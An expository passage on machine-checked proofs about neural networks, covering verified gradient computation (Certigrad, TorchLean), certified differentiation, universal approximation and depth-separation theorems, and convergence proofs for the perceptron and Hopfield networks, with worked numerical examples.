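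Each random program has a mathematical reading, `E`, and an executable one, `run`. `E` takes any function f and returns the average of f over the program's outputs. `run` takes the state of a random number generator and returns one output together with the generator's new state. For the program "draw z from the standard normal distribution and return θ + z", `E` gives the integral of φ(z) · f(θ + z) over all z, where φ is the density of z. `run` draws one z and adds θ to it.

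Selsam and colleagues defined `E` and `run` side by side, so that they correspond for larger programs if they correspond for primitive ones. A primitive distribution is a density paired with a sampling procedure, and Certigrad's proof assumes that the procedure samples from that density. If the normal sampler produced numbers with the wrong spread, the theorem would still be true, but the gradients in training would be wrong.

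In the mathematical reading, a program that draws several numbers becomes several nested integrals, which Lean can't simply evaluate. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) avoids this awkward representation with a translator that turns a random program into an ordinary function of uniform random numbers drawn in advance. A biased coin, for example, becomes a function of its bias and one such number. Lean can evaluate these functions, and the randomness appears only in the distribution of their inputs. The translator also proves that the functions are measurable. It suits straight-line programs best. Stochastic gradient descent is a loop, so Tristan and colleagues suggest translating the gradient calculation and leaving the loop in the older form. They used Mathlib's measure theory instead of assuming it, but had to write about 2,500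 lines of probability theory then missing from Mathlib.

### Writing the program during the proof

Selsam and colleagues wrote their program by trying to prove it correct in Lean, starting with a version of backpropagation that always returned zero. When the proof needed induction on some data structure, they made the program recurse on that structure. When a branch had to return a value with a certain average, they worked backwards to find the value.

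This produced a simple program that handled one weight at a time and stored no intermediate results. Such a program can repeat a lot of work. If each step squares the previous result, every value feeds into the next multiplication twice, and after 30 steps there are over a billion paths from the end back to the start. A program that stores the gradient at each node needs only 30 steps instead of following every path separately.

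Selsam and colleagues therefore wrote a version that stores its results (memoization) and handles all the weights together. They then proved that it gives the same answers as the simple version. The code was short, but during the proof they found two errors in it, one conceptual and one syntactic.

This method took substantially more work overall, but Selsam and colleagues found it less mentally demanding because Lean kept track of how the parts fit together.

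### Training an autoencoder with Certigrad

The test case was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images. An encoder network turns an image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in a short code. The system draws each number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a decoder network produces an approximation of the image from the code. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that keeps the distributions close to the standard normal.

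The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. One can estimate it from random draws, but for normal distributions it has an exact formula,

½ (σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²)

for each number in the code. Certigrad can replace the random estimate with the exact formula, and Selsam and colleagues proved that the replacement leaves the loss unchanged. The formula contains the integral from the earlier example. At μ = σ = 1 the penalty is 0.5, but with the wrong sign on μ² it would be −0.5, which is impossible because a KL divergence is never negative. Training would then reward the encoder for moving μ away from zero.

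They also verified a step called reparameterization. It replaces a node that draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ with nodes that draw z from the standard normal distribution, multiply it by σ and add μ. The weights then no longer affect any distribution, and ordinary backpropagation works. In the small example above, the cost becomes (θ + Z)² and its gradient 2(θ + Z). The gradient's average is still 2θ, but its standard deviation at θ = 1 falls from 5.5 to 2, so 7.5 times fewer samples give the same precision.

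After applying both steps, Selsam and colleagues used their tactic to prove that the resulting model meets all four conditions. They then trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with two-layer encoder and decoder networks. For comparison, they trained the same model in TensorFlow with the same optimizer, Adam, on the same two processor cores. The losses fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proof adds no running time because Lean checks it once, during development. Most of the running time is spent multiplying matrices, for which Certigrad uses Eigen, an optimized C++ library.

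That speed depends on the unverified parts described earlier, Eigen and floating-point numbers. Certigrad also takes the real numbers, the integral and the gradient as given, and many of their properties as axioms. The theorem covers only the gradient, not Adam or any sequence of steps, so it would still be true if Adam's step size were so large that the loss exploded.

### Backpropagation and Mathlib's derivative

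By 2026 nobody had to assume the calculus. Mathlib defines the derivative of a function f at a point x as a linear map L for which

(f(x + h) − f(x) − L(h)) / ‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

This is called the Fréchet derivative. For functions between lists of numbers, L is a matrix. Mathlib has proofs of the chain rule and the other standard rules. George and colleagues used them to prove that TorchLean's backpropagation is correct.

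Let G be a computation graph, and let J be its derivative at x. The entry in row i and column j of J is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Backpropagation starts from a list of numbers s, one for each output, called the seed. The theorem is

backprop(G, x, s) = Jᵀs,

where Jᵀ, the adjoint of J, is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. For a loss with a single output and a seed of 1, this is the gradient.

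In the two-neuron network from the previous section, both neurons are active at the input (0, 0), and the rows of J are (2.7, 0) and (1, 0.01). For the gradient of y₁ − y₂, the seed s is (1, −1), so Jᵀs is (1.7, −0.01). Backpropagation computes this by sending 1 back through the first neuron and −1 through the second, then adding their contributions to each input. For x₁, these are 2.7 and −1. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 2.7 or −1 for x₁, depending on the order, instead of 1.7.

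The proof begins with algebra. Each operation has a backward rule and a forward rule, which computes how the outputs respond to a small change in the inputs. In the example, changing the input by (0.1, 0.2) changes the outputs by (0.27, 0.102). Multiplying those changes by the seed and adding gives 0.27 − 0.102 = 0.168. Multiplying the input changes by the result of backpropagation and adding gives 0.1 · 1.7 − 0.2 · 0.01, which is also 0.168. George and colleagues proved that if these two sums always agree for every operation, they agree for the whole graph.

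The totals would agree even if every forward and backward rule returned zero, so the proof also requires each forward rule to match Mathlib's derivative. The chain rule then extends the result to the whole graph, one node at a time.

The theorem assumes that the rules for the individual operations are correct, and each kind of operation needs a separate proof. In practice, mistakes are likely in these rules. TorchLean's *Proof Systems Beyond Bounds* explains that if someone gives PyTorch a wrong backward rule for a custom operation, PyTorch may run the rule exactly as written and return the wrong gradient. George and colleagues' paper lists proofs for matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax, layer normalization and unmasked attention, among others. It lists whole GPT-style networks, pooling and random number generation as not covered.

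According to its documentation, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean now has a proof that the stored gradient is correct for each of the 166 numerical inputs to operations that take a fixed number of them. A tactic can also check a backward rule that a user writes by hand, and the documentation's example is softplus, with the derivative eˣ/(1 + eˣ). If the derivative is wrong, the tactic fails and displays the equations it couldn't prove. Certigrad works in much the same way, but TorchLean uses Mathlib's derivative.

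TorchLean's theorem is about graphs without random nodes, so it doesn't replace Certigrad's theorem about averages. After reparameterization, the random numbers are extra inputs, and TorchLean's theorem shows that the computed gradient is correct for each draw. Showing that the average gradient is also correct would still require a proof that the gradient can be moved inside the integral. The theorem also covers only first derivatives.

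PyTorch normally builds its graph while the program runs, which allows ordinary loops and branches. TorchLean has a similar mode, and George and colleagues proved that for each completed run there is a graph with the same values and gradients. In *Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-By-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library*, de Vilhena and Pottier (2021) verified the code of a library that differentiates this way. The library changes memory as it runs, passes functions as values, and uses effect handlers, which let one piece of code pause another and resume it later. Their machine-checked proof uses separation logic, a logic for programs that modify memory. They describe the result as an advanced exercise in program verification that could help people verify more realistic systems.

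### A separate proof for each derivative

Another approach is to leave the differentiation program unverified and have it produce a proof with each answer, as *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) does. Given a function of one variable, its `differentiate` command returns a derivative, a condition on the variable, and a proof that the derivative is correct wherever the condition holds. Lean's kernel then checks the proof.

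For f(x) = log(3/x), the command finds Mathlib's theorem about the logarithm of a function, which requires 3/x ≠ 0 and leaves 3/x to differentiate. The quotient rule does that and requires x ≠ 0. The command returns an unsimplified formula,

((0 · x − 3 · 1)/x²) / (3/x),

which equals −1/x, with the condition that x ≠ 0 and 3/x ≠ 0. It collects both requirements from the theorems it used, so the user doesn't have to supply them.

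Shahin tested the command on 500 randomly generated functions built from arithmetic, powers, logarithms and trigonometric functions. It differentiated all of them, in a median time of 0.18 seconds, and every proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The command is fast because it uses an index of Mathlib's derivative theorems. Without the index, it tried the theorems in order, took 8.6 times as long on the median function, and reached Lean's time limit on 12 of the 500.

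A proof of this kind can be correct but useless if it assumes a condition that never holds. In Mathlib, division by zero gives zero, so 1/(x − x) is zero for every x and its derivative is zero. But the quotient rule requires x − x ≠ 0, which is never true, so the theorem applies to no x. This happened with one of the 500 functions, which contained the factor 84 + (−84). Shahin suggests having the command search for a point where the condition holds.

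The older proof assistants HOL4, Isabelle and Coq have similar tools that differentiate an expression and prove the result, but they leave the conditions as hypotheses or as goals for the user to prove. Other researchers used Coq to verify a differentiation program itself, proving that O∂yssée is correct for a subset of Fortran programs. A proof about the program is more practical for neural networks, because training needs a new gradient with respect to every weight at every step. Shahin's command handles only one variable, though Mathlib has the theorems needed to extend it to several.

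### What to do where ReLU has no derivative

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at zero. Software has to return something there, and the usual choice is 0. This can give a wrong answer even at a point where the whole function has a derivative. For every x,

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x,

so the slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, though, backpropagation uses a slope of 0 for both ReLUs and returns 0. A theorem that backpropagation finds the derivative of every ReLU network wherever one exists would therefore be false.

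Certigrad avoids the problem of ReLU having no derivative at zero by requiring differentiability. Its condition `GradsExist` excludes a ReLU in the relevant part of the graph if some random draw could make the ReLU's input exactly zero. Selsam and colleagues illustrate Certigrad with an autoencoder whose activations, softplus and sigmoid, are smooth. George and colleagues prove that TorchLean's rule for ReLU is correct at any point where none of the ReLU's inputs is zero. They don't claim that the rule computes a derivative at zero, and TorchLean has separate theorems about which value it uses there. Shahin's command doesn't yet handle functions defined by cases, because supporting them would require theorems that hold on only part of the domain.

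*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a book with an accompanying library, shows how a theorem about ReLU's gradient can be trivially true. Mathlib's `fderiv` returns the derivative where it exists and zero elsewhere. For ReLU, max-pooling and one small network, the library defines the backward pass as whatever `fderiv` returns. The theorem that the backward pass equals the derivative then holds by definition, and its proof is just `rfl`. This doesn't verify the GPU code, which uses an ordinary ReLU rule. The library therefore also has versions with nontrivial proofs, which assume that no ReLU input is zero. TorchLean guards against such trivial theorems by registering a gradient theorem only if its statement compares the stored backward rule with the actual derivative.

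Over the real numbers, these exceptions normally have total probability zero because they require some ReLU input to be exactly zero, but this need not hold for the finite set of numbers that computers use. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* therefore studies how often networks restricted to such numbers have weights at which backpropagation gives the wrong derivative or no derivative exists. Exact zeros can also arise from ordinary settings. For example, if all the biases start at zero and every pixel of the input image is zero, every ReLU input in the first layer is zero.

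### From the theorem to the GPU

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* goes further than Certigrad in connecting the proofs with the code that runs. The library contains 48 theorems about backward passes, from single layers to complete networks such as a vision transformer. They use Mathlib's derivative and only the standard axioms. A correct formula doesn't help if the code generator multiplies by the wrong matrix, so the library represents the GPU program as a Lean data structure, with entries such as "multiply by this matrix" and "keep only the numbers where x is positive".

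The library gives that data structure a mathematical meaning, and a theorem shows that this meaning equals the proved gradient. A small printer then writes one GPU instruction for each entry, in a language called StableHLO. The printer and the compiler that reads its output have not been proved correct. Proving the printer correct would require a formal definition of StableHLO, which doesn't exist. As a check, the book's code compares the compiled program with separate implementations in NumPy and JAX.

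The library also has theorems about rounding. They assume that each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, which is true of 32-bit arithmetic except for extremely small or large numbers. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, which reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST, the book compares the proved bounds with the differences measured between 32-bit and 64-bit training:

| Quantity | Proved bound on the error | Largest measured error |
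|---|---|---|
| network's output scores | 5,100 | 0.000016 |
| gradient with respect to the scores | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| last-layer weight after one step | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |

The bound of 0.021 is informative because each entry of that gradient lies between −1 and 1. The bound of 1.25 on the weights is too loose to be informative, since no weight in the network is larger than 0.6 and the bound therefore allows errors more than twice the size of any weight. The proofs assume that every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same direction, which hardly ever happens.

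In exact arithmetic a ReLU input only has to be nonzero, but with rounding it must be further from zero than the accumulated rounding error. Otherwise, rounding can change the input's sign, and the backward pass then blocks a gradient it should let through, or lets through one it should block. In the MNIST experiment, none of the 29.5 million ReLU inputs that the book's test compared changed sign.

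## Proofs about which functions networks can represent

Gradient descent can find a function only if some setting of the network's weights computes it. For example, the one-weight network f_w(x) = w·x can represent only straight lines through the origin, so no training could make it compute |x|. Two ReLU neurons are enough, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). No ReLU network can compute x² exactly, because its output always consists of straight pieces, but a large one can come very close. Theorems about expressiveness concern how close a type of network can get to a function and how many neurons this takes. They cover every setting of the weights, whether or not training would find it.

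### Any continuous function of one input

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between the inputs and the output) can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy. The proof, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) outlines, uses two theorems of functional analysis, Hahn–Banach and Riesz representation. It shows that a suitable network exists but gives no upper limit on the number of neurons needed.

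Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function and Formal Proof of the Universal Approximation Theorem*, used Isabelle to check a proof that constructs the network, following a method by Costarelli and Spigler. The activation σ can be any bounded function that is sigmoidal, meaning that σ(x) tends to 0 as x goes to −∞ and to 1 as x goes to +∞. Let f be continuous on an interval from a to b, with a < b, and let ε > 0. The theorem is that there are a whole number N ≥ 1 and a weight w > 0 for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the interval, where

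G(x) = f(a) · σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σ (f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁)) · σ(w(x − xₖ)), summed over k = 2, …, N + 1.

The points from x₁ = a to the last point, b, are evenly spaced, and x₀ lies one step to the left of a. G is a network with one input and N + 1 neurons, all with the same input weight w.

When w is large, each neuron switches from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around a different point, so G is nearly a staircase. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1 and N = 4, the steps are at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with heights 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.4375. The fit is poor because just before x = 1 the staircase is at 0.5625, while f is almost 1. With N = 100, the tallest step is 0.0199, and the largest error is roughly the same.

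The proof splits the error into two parts. The outputs of neurons far from x are not exactly 0 or 1, and a larger w reduces that error. Near x, the staircase differs from f by about the height of a step, and a larger N makes the steps lower. Bounding these two errors takes about two-thirds of the 1,350-line proof. Bryant and colleagues had to treat many cases separately, partly because a neuron's output may be exactly zero, and multiplying both sides of a strict inequality by zero makes them equal.

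The theorem has no formula for N or w, but the proof does. Bryant and colleagues work it out for

f(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.3 sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x)

between 0 and 1, with the ordinary sigmoid as the activation. For an error below 0.01, 6,926 neurons and a w of about 61,000 are enough, though a smaller network might also do.

Building G requires knowing the value of f at every grid point, because the output weights are differences between those values. A learner has only a sample of examples, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find these weights. The theorem even covers the step function that jumps from 0 to 1, which Bryant and colleagues prove to be sigmoidal in their library entry, *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem* (2026). A step has slope zero everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient would give no information about where to move the jump.

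### ReLU networks and several inputs

ReLU is unbounded, so the Isabelle theorem doesn't apply to it directly. It does apply to max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), which is bounded and sigmoidal, so a ReLU network with twice as many neurons can do the same job. TorchLean has a more economical construction. The theorem in TorchLean's *Universal approximation (1D, constructive)* covers any function on an interval that has a Lipschitz constant. The network joins points on the function's graph with straight lines. For x² between 0 and 1, with four pieces, it is

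0.25 · max(0, x) + 0.5 · max(0, x − 0.25) + 0.5 · max(0, x − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, x − 0.75).

This is never wrong by more than 0.016, whereas the staircase with N = 4 was wrong by up to 0.44.

The Lipschitz condition excludes some continuous functions, such as √x between 0 and 1, which is infinitely steep at 0. A second theorem, in TorchLean's *ReLU approximation on compact sets (nD)*, doesn't need the condition and allows any number of inputs. It covers every continuous function on a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. The proof starts with the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which provides a polynomial close to the function. It then rewrites each product of inputs using powers of sums and differences. The simplest case is

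x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Each power depends on a single number, such as x₁ + x₂, so the theorem for one input provides the neurons.

Both Lean theorems are about the network type that TorchLean uses elsewhere, and a lemma shows that two explicit layers compute the sum of ReLUs. The Isabelle theorem is about the formula for G, and nothing connects it to a network type such as Brucker and Stell's.

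Leshno and three colleagues proved on paper in 1993 that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, unless the activation is a polynomial. If the activation is a polynomial of degree 3, for example, the network always computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, however many neurons it has. Leorasz has begun to formalize this theorem in Lean in *uat_proof*, but describes only a first version of the first step as finished.

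TorchLean's theorem for several inputs does not limit the number of neurons, so the network could be too large for any computer to store, and therefore useless. Adding depth can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed.

### Deep and shallow circuits

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) studied convolutional arithmetic circuits, which are networks that only add and multiply. The input is a list of N vectors of M numbers each, such as patches of an image, where N is a power of two. The circuit alternates between multiplying each vector by a matrix of weights and merging vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. The deep circuit merges vectors in pairs, reducing N vectors to N/2, then N/4, and finally one, while the shallow circuit merges all N at once. In both, a last matrix turns the merged vector into the output.

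Let Z be the number of entries in each vector that the shallow circuit merges. Let r be the smaller of M and the number of entries in each vector that the deep circuit merges first. The theorem is that if

Z < r^(N/2),

the deep circuit computes something the shallow one can't, except on a set of weights of measure zero. Such a set has no volume in the space of weights, just as a line has no area in a plane. If someone draws the deep circuit's weights at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of hitting the set is zero. The theorem holds whether or not the matrices in a layer share their weights.

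Suppose there are 64 input vectors and every vector in the deep circuit, including the output, has two entries. Without sharing, the deep circuit has 508 weights. Except in those rare cases, a shallow circuit needs a Z of at least 2³² to match it, and therefore about 560 billion weights.

Bentkamp, Blanchette and Klakow proved this theorem in Isabelle. They presented an earlier version in 2017 and described the proof in *A Formal Proof of the Expressiveness of Deep Learning* (2018). Cohen and colleagues also compared circuits of any two depths, which the Isabelle proof doesn't cover. In the example, a circuit that merges in two stages needs vectors with 65,536 entries before its last merge, while one that merges in three stages needs vectors with 256 entries.

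### From a function to a determinant

A small deep circuit is enough to follow the proof. It has four input vectors a, b, c and d, with two entries each, and computes

y = (a₁b₁ + t · a₂b₂) · (c₁d₁ + s · c₂d₂),

where s and t are weights. Here r = 2 and N = 4, so r^(N/2) = 4.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

y = a₁b₁c₁d₁ + s · a₁b₁c₂d₂ + t · a₂b₂c₁d₁ + st · a₂b₂c₂d₂.

Every circuit of this type computes a weighted sum of products, each with one entry from each input vector, so the coefficients determine the function. The coefficients form a tensor with one index for each input vector. Of the 16 possible products here, 12 have coefficient zero.

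In the shallow circuit, each of the Z merged entries is a product of N weighted sums, one for each input vector, and the output is a weighted sum of these products. The smallest number of products that can add up to a given tensor is its CP-rank. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the function only if Z is at least the CP-rank. Since the CP-rank is hard to calculate, the proof arranges the coefficients in a matrix and uses the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The rows stand for the choice of entries from a and c, and the columns for the choice from b and d:

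| | b₁d₁ | b₁d₂ | b₂d₁ | b₂d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁c₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁c₂ | 0 | s | 0 | 0 |
| a₂c₁ | 0 | 0 | t | 0 |
| a₂c₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | st |

A single product of weighted sums gives a matrix in which each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Such a matrix has rank at most 1, so the sum of Z of them has rank at most Z. If s and t are nonzero, the matrix above has rank 4, so the shallow circuit needs Z ≥ 4.

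A square matrix has full rank exactly when its determinant isn't zero. The determinant here is s²t². For larger circuits, the proof takes the determinant of a suitable square part of the matrix. That determinant is a polynomial in the weights, because the circuit only adds and multiplies. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. In the example, that set consists of the lines s = 0 and t = 0 in the plane of pairs (s, t).

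The last step is to show that the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, which requires only one setting of the weights where it is nonzero. Bentkamp and colleagues choose simple matrices of zeros and ones that make the square part the identity matrix with r^(N/2) rows, whose determinant is 1. With four input vectors of two entries each, this is the example with s = t = 1.

One exception occurs when t = 0, because then y = a₁b₁(c₁d₁ + s · c₂d₂), which a shallow circuit with Z = 2 can compute.

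### What changed when the proof became formal

Cohen and colleagues' proof was one long induction over the layers. At each layer, they combined tensors, matrices, polynomials and measure theory to show that the rank grows as required for almost all weights. Bentkamp and colleagues restructured the proof before formalizing it in Isabelle. In their version, one induction constructs a single polynomial for the whole circuit, and another shows that it is nonzero at the chosen weights. They use measure theory only once, at the end.

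This also gave the stronger theorem that the exceptional weights all lie in the zero set of one nonzero polynomial. Cohen and Shashua later found the same result independently. A computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights, and any finite set has measure zero, so the original theorem would still be true if every setting a computer can store were an exception.

Zero sets of polynomials are more regular, and results from algebraic geometry limit how much of the weight space can lie within a distance ε of one. Bentkamp and colleagues calculated this limit for a circuit with 65,536 input vectors of 100 entries each. It was informative only for ε below 2⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, whereas they put the precision of modern computers at roughly 2⁻⁶⁴. Depth may therefore help less on real computers than the theorem suggests, but the calculation doesn't show this because it gives only an upper limit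 on the number of exceptions.

The Isabelle theorem rules out only a shallow circuit that gives exactly the same output for every input. In the small example with s = 1 and t = 0.001, an exact match needs Z = 4. If t is replaced with zero, Z = 2 is enough, and the output changes by at most 0.002 when all inputs lie between −1 and 1. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for almost all weights, a shallow circuit with Z < r^(N/2) can't get arbitrarily close to the deep one. This is compatible with the example because the error can be small without being arbitrarily small.

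The original proof took about eight pages, and the formal version takes about 2,000 lines. Bentkamp and colleagues wrote another 5,000 lines of general mathematics, partly because of how Isabelle's types work. Isabelle's analysis library makes a matrix's dimensions part of its type, but a type in Isabelle can't depend on a number such as r^(N/2), which varies with the circuit. So they used another library, which has one type for matrices of all sizes, and added a definition of rank. The measure on the space of weights had the same problem, so they defined a new one whose dimension is an ordinary number. Lean and Coq allow types to depend on numbers, as TorchLean's shapes do.

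Tensors don't appear in the final statement of the theorem, so to trust it, a reader has to check the definition of the circuits but not the new tensor library.

### Depth in ordinary ReLU networks

Convolutional arithmetic circuits merge vectors by multiplication, whereas image networks usually apply ReLU and then take a maximum or an average. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the circuits are equivalent to SimNets, which had given promising results in image recognition. By 2018 Bentkamp and colleagues described the circuits as easy to analyse but little used. Cohen and Shashua showed that the theorem fails for convolutional ReLU networks. For those networks, the exceptional set has positive measure, so random weights can fall in that set.

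Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, proved a depth theorem for ordinary ReLU networks. It concerns one function of n inputs,

F(x) = sin(4π√n · ‖x‖²),

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the error ε is the square root of the average squared difference from F. All weights must be smaller than a constant times n + log(1/ε). For every large enough even n and every small enough ε, and up to constant factors:

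- a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^(n/4) / (n + log(1/ε))² neurons
- a network with two hidden layers needs at most n^(5/2) · (n + log(1/ε)) / ε neurons in each layer.

To build the network with two hidden layers, Bortolotto and colleagues use the first layer to approximate the square of each input with straight line segments. The sum of these squares approximates ‖x‖², and the second layer approximates the sine of that number in the same way.

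With one hidden layer, each neuron responds to changes in the input along only one direction, whereas F depends only on the distance from the origin. Bortolotto and colleagues split both the neurons and F into parts of different polynomial degree. In degrees n and above, the correlation between a neuron and a function of distance alone is at most 2^(−n/4). F oscillates so fast that polynomials of lower degree can't approximate it well, so a fixed share of F lies in these high degrees. Each neuron can contribute only a tiny part of that share, so the network needs exponentially many neurons. The argument needs the limit on the weights, because a neuron with enormous weights could contribute more.

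Bortolotto and colleagues checked every theorem and lemma in Lean with help from the language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol, and they personally reviewed the formal statements of the theorems. An automatic check confirms that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers almost every function that a deep circuit can compute, whereas this one covers a single, rapidly oscillating function. It also shows an advantage for depth only when there are many inputs. Ignoring logarithms and the constants, which the theorem doesn't specify, the bounds for n = 400 are about 8 × 10²⁴ neurons with one hidden layer and 1.3 × 10⁹/ε with two. For n = 100, they are about 3,400 and 10⁷/ε, which shows no advantage for the deeper network.

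## Proofs that a training procedure converges

Training can fail even if good weights exist and the gradient code is correct. For example, the one-weight network from the first section, with x = 2 and y = 6, has loss (2w − 6)² and gradient 8(w − 3). The best weight is 3, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w − 3 by 1 − 8η. With η = 0.1, each step shrinks the distance from 3 to a fifth of what it was. With η = 0.25, training that starts at w = 1 alternates between 5 and 1 forever. With η = 0.3, each step moves the weight further from 3.

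A convergence theorem states where a procedure ends up, under what conditions, and sometimes how long it takes. The end point matters because it could be a set of weights that labels every training example correctly, or merely a point where the gradient is small.

### The perceptron can make only so many mistakes

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957, is a single neuron with weights w. It labels an input x as +1 if w·x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Each input includes a constant 1, so one of the weights acts as the bias. Training goes through the examples in order, repeatedly. Whenever the perceptron mislabels an input x whose correct label is l, training replaces w with w + l·x. Training stops after a complete pass without mistakes.

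*Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (Murphy, Gray and Stewart, 2017) proves in Coq that perceptron training stops if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights w* label every example correctly. The proof compares two bounds on the length of the weight vector w. Let R be the length of the longest input, and let w* have length 1. Let the margin γ be the smallest value of l(w*·x) over all the examples, where x is an example's input and l is its label. Suppose w starts at zero and training has made k mistakes.

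- Each mistake raises w*·w by at least γ, so w*·w ≥ kγ. Since w* has length 1, w has length at least kγ.
- Each mistake changes the squared length of w to ‖w‖² + 2l(w·x) + ‖x‖². The middle term isn't positive, because w got this example wrong. The squared length therefore grows by at most R² each time, and ‖w‖² ≤ kR².

Together these give k²γ² ≤ kR², so k ≤ R²/γ².

If the examples have length at most R = 1 and the margin γ is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. After a 101st mistake, the weight vector w would have to have length at least 10.1 and at most √101, or about 10.05, which is impossible. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of examples, but halving the margin quadruples it. Murphy and colleagues' version allows any starting weights, which changes the constants.

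### Turning the loop into a Coq function

Coq accepts a recursive function only if it always terminates, and the perceptron runs forever on data that aren't separable. Murphy and colleagues therefore gave the function an extra argument E, called fuel, which limits the number of passes. If the fuel runs out, the function returns `None`. In simplified notation, the theorem about training data T and starting weights w0 is:

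```coq
Theorem perceptron_converges : forall T w0,
  (linearly_separable T ->
    exists w E0, forall E, E >= E0 ->
      perceptron E T w0 = Some w)
  /\
  (forall E w, perceptron E T w0 = Some w ->
    correctly_classified T w).
```

The second half is easy to prove, because the function returns weights only after a pass without mistakes. Proving the first half requires counting the mistakes, which the function doesn't do. Murphy and colleagues wrote another version of the function that returns the list of examples it misclassified, proved that the two versions stop under the same conditions, and applied the two inequalities to the list. The proof uses rational numbers and no axioms.

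Nobody knows the margin before running the program, so nobody knows how much fuel is enough. When Coq translates the program into the programming language Haskell, a special instruction supplies infinite fuel, so the Haskell program can run forever on data that aren't separable.

Murphy and colleagues timed the program on measurements of 150 iris flowers and on 208 sonar readings of rocks and metal cylinders:

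| Program | Iris | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Coq, plain translation to Haskell | 0.049 s | 95.4 h |
| Coq, optimized translation | 0.027 s | 2.14 h |
| C++ with exact fractions | 0.039 s | 6.56 h |
| C++ with floating-point numbers | 0.021 s | 48.8 s |
| Coq checker for the C++ weights | 0.027 s | 0.295 s |

The sonar data took 275,227 passes, and the iris data took four. The optimized translation uses Haskell's built-in fractions and lists, which the proof doesn't cover. The floating-point program was much faster, but because of rounding errors its final weights mislabelled two of the 208 sonar readings. The checker takes weights from any source and tests them in one verified pass over the data. If it accepts the weights, they separate the data, but the check doesn't guarantee that the program searching for weights will finish.

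The theorem covers a single neuron with a hard threshold. Murphy and colleagues note that a perceptron with a sigmoid output isn't guaranteed to converge. They also say they knew of no convergence proof, even on paper, that accounts for rounding errors.

### A Hopfield network settles

Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, used Lean to study networks with loops. In a Hopfield network, every neuron has the value 1 or −1. Each pair of neurons is connected with the same weight in both directions, and no neuron connects to itself. The weights stay fixed, so convergence here refers to the neurons' values. To update neuron u, the network multiplies each other neuron's value by the weight of its connection to u and adds up the results. Neuron u becomes 1 if this sum, net_u, is at least its threshold θ_u, and −1 otherwise.

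Consider three neurons with thresholds of zero and weights w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = 1 and w₂₃ = −1. The energy of a state a is

E = −(w₁₂a₁a₂ + w₁₃a₁a₃ + w₂₃a₂a₃) = a₁a₂ − a₁a₃ + a₂a₃.

Suppose the network starts at (−1, 1, 1) and updates its neurons in order:

| Neuron updated | Weighted sum | New state | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | (1, −1, 1) | −3 |
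| 3 | 2 | (1, −1, 1) | −3 |

No further update changes the last state, so it is stable. If neuron 3 had updated first, the network would have reached (−1, 1, −1), which is also stable. The theorem guarantees that the network reaches a stable state, but not which one.

In general, the energy also includes a term θ_u·a_u for each neuron, and updating neuron u changes the energy by

(old value − new value) · (net_u − θ_u).

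If a neuron switches from 1 to −1, its sum is below the threshold and the energy falls. If it switches from −1 to 1, the energy falls or stays the same, and the number of neurons at 1 goes up. The network therefore can't return to a state it has left. Since n neurons have only 2ⁿ states, the network must eventually stop changing.

While writing this proof in Lean, Cipollina and colleagues found that textbook versions often leave out a condition they call fairness, which requires that every neuron keep getting updates. In the example, a schedule that updates only neurons 1 and 3 would leave the network at (1, 1, 1) forever, although updating neuron 2 would change it. If the neurons take turns in a fixed order, the network settles within n · 2ⁿ updates, which is 24 for three neurons and about 10³² for a hundred.

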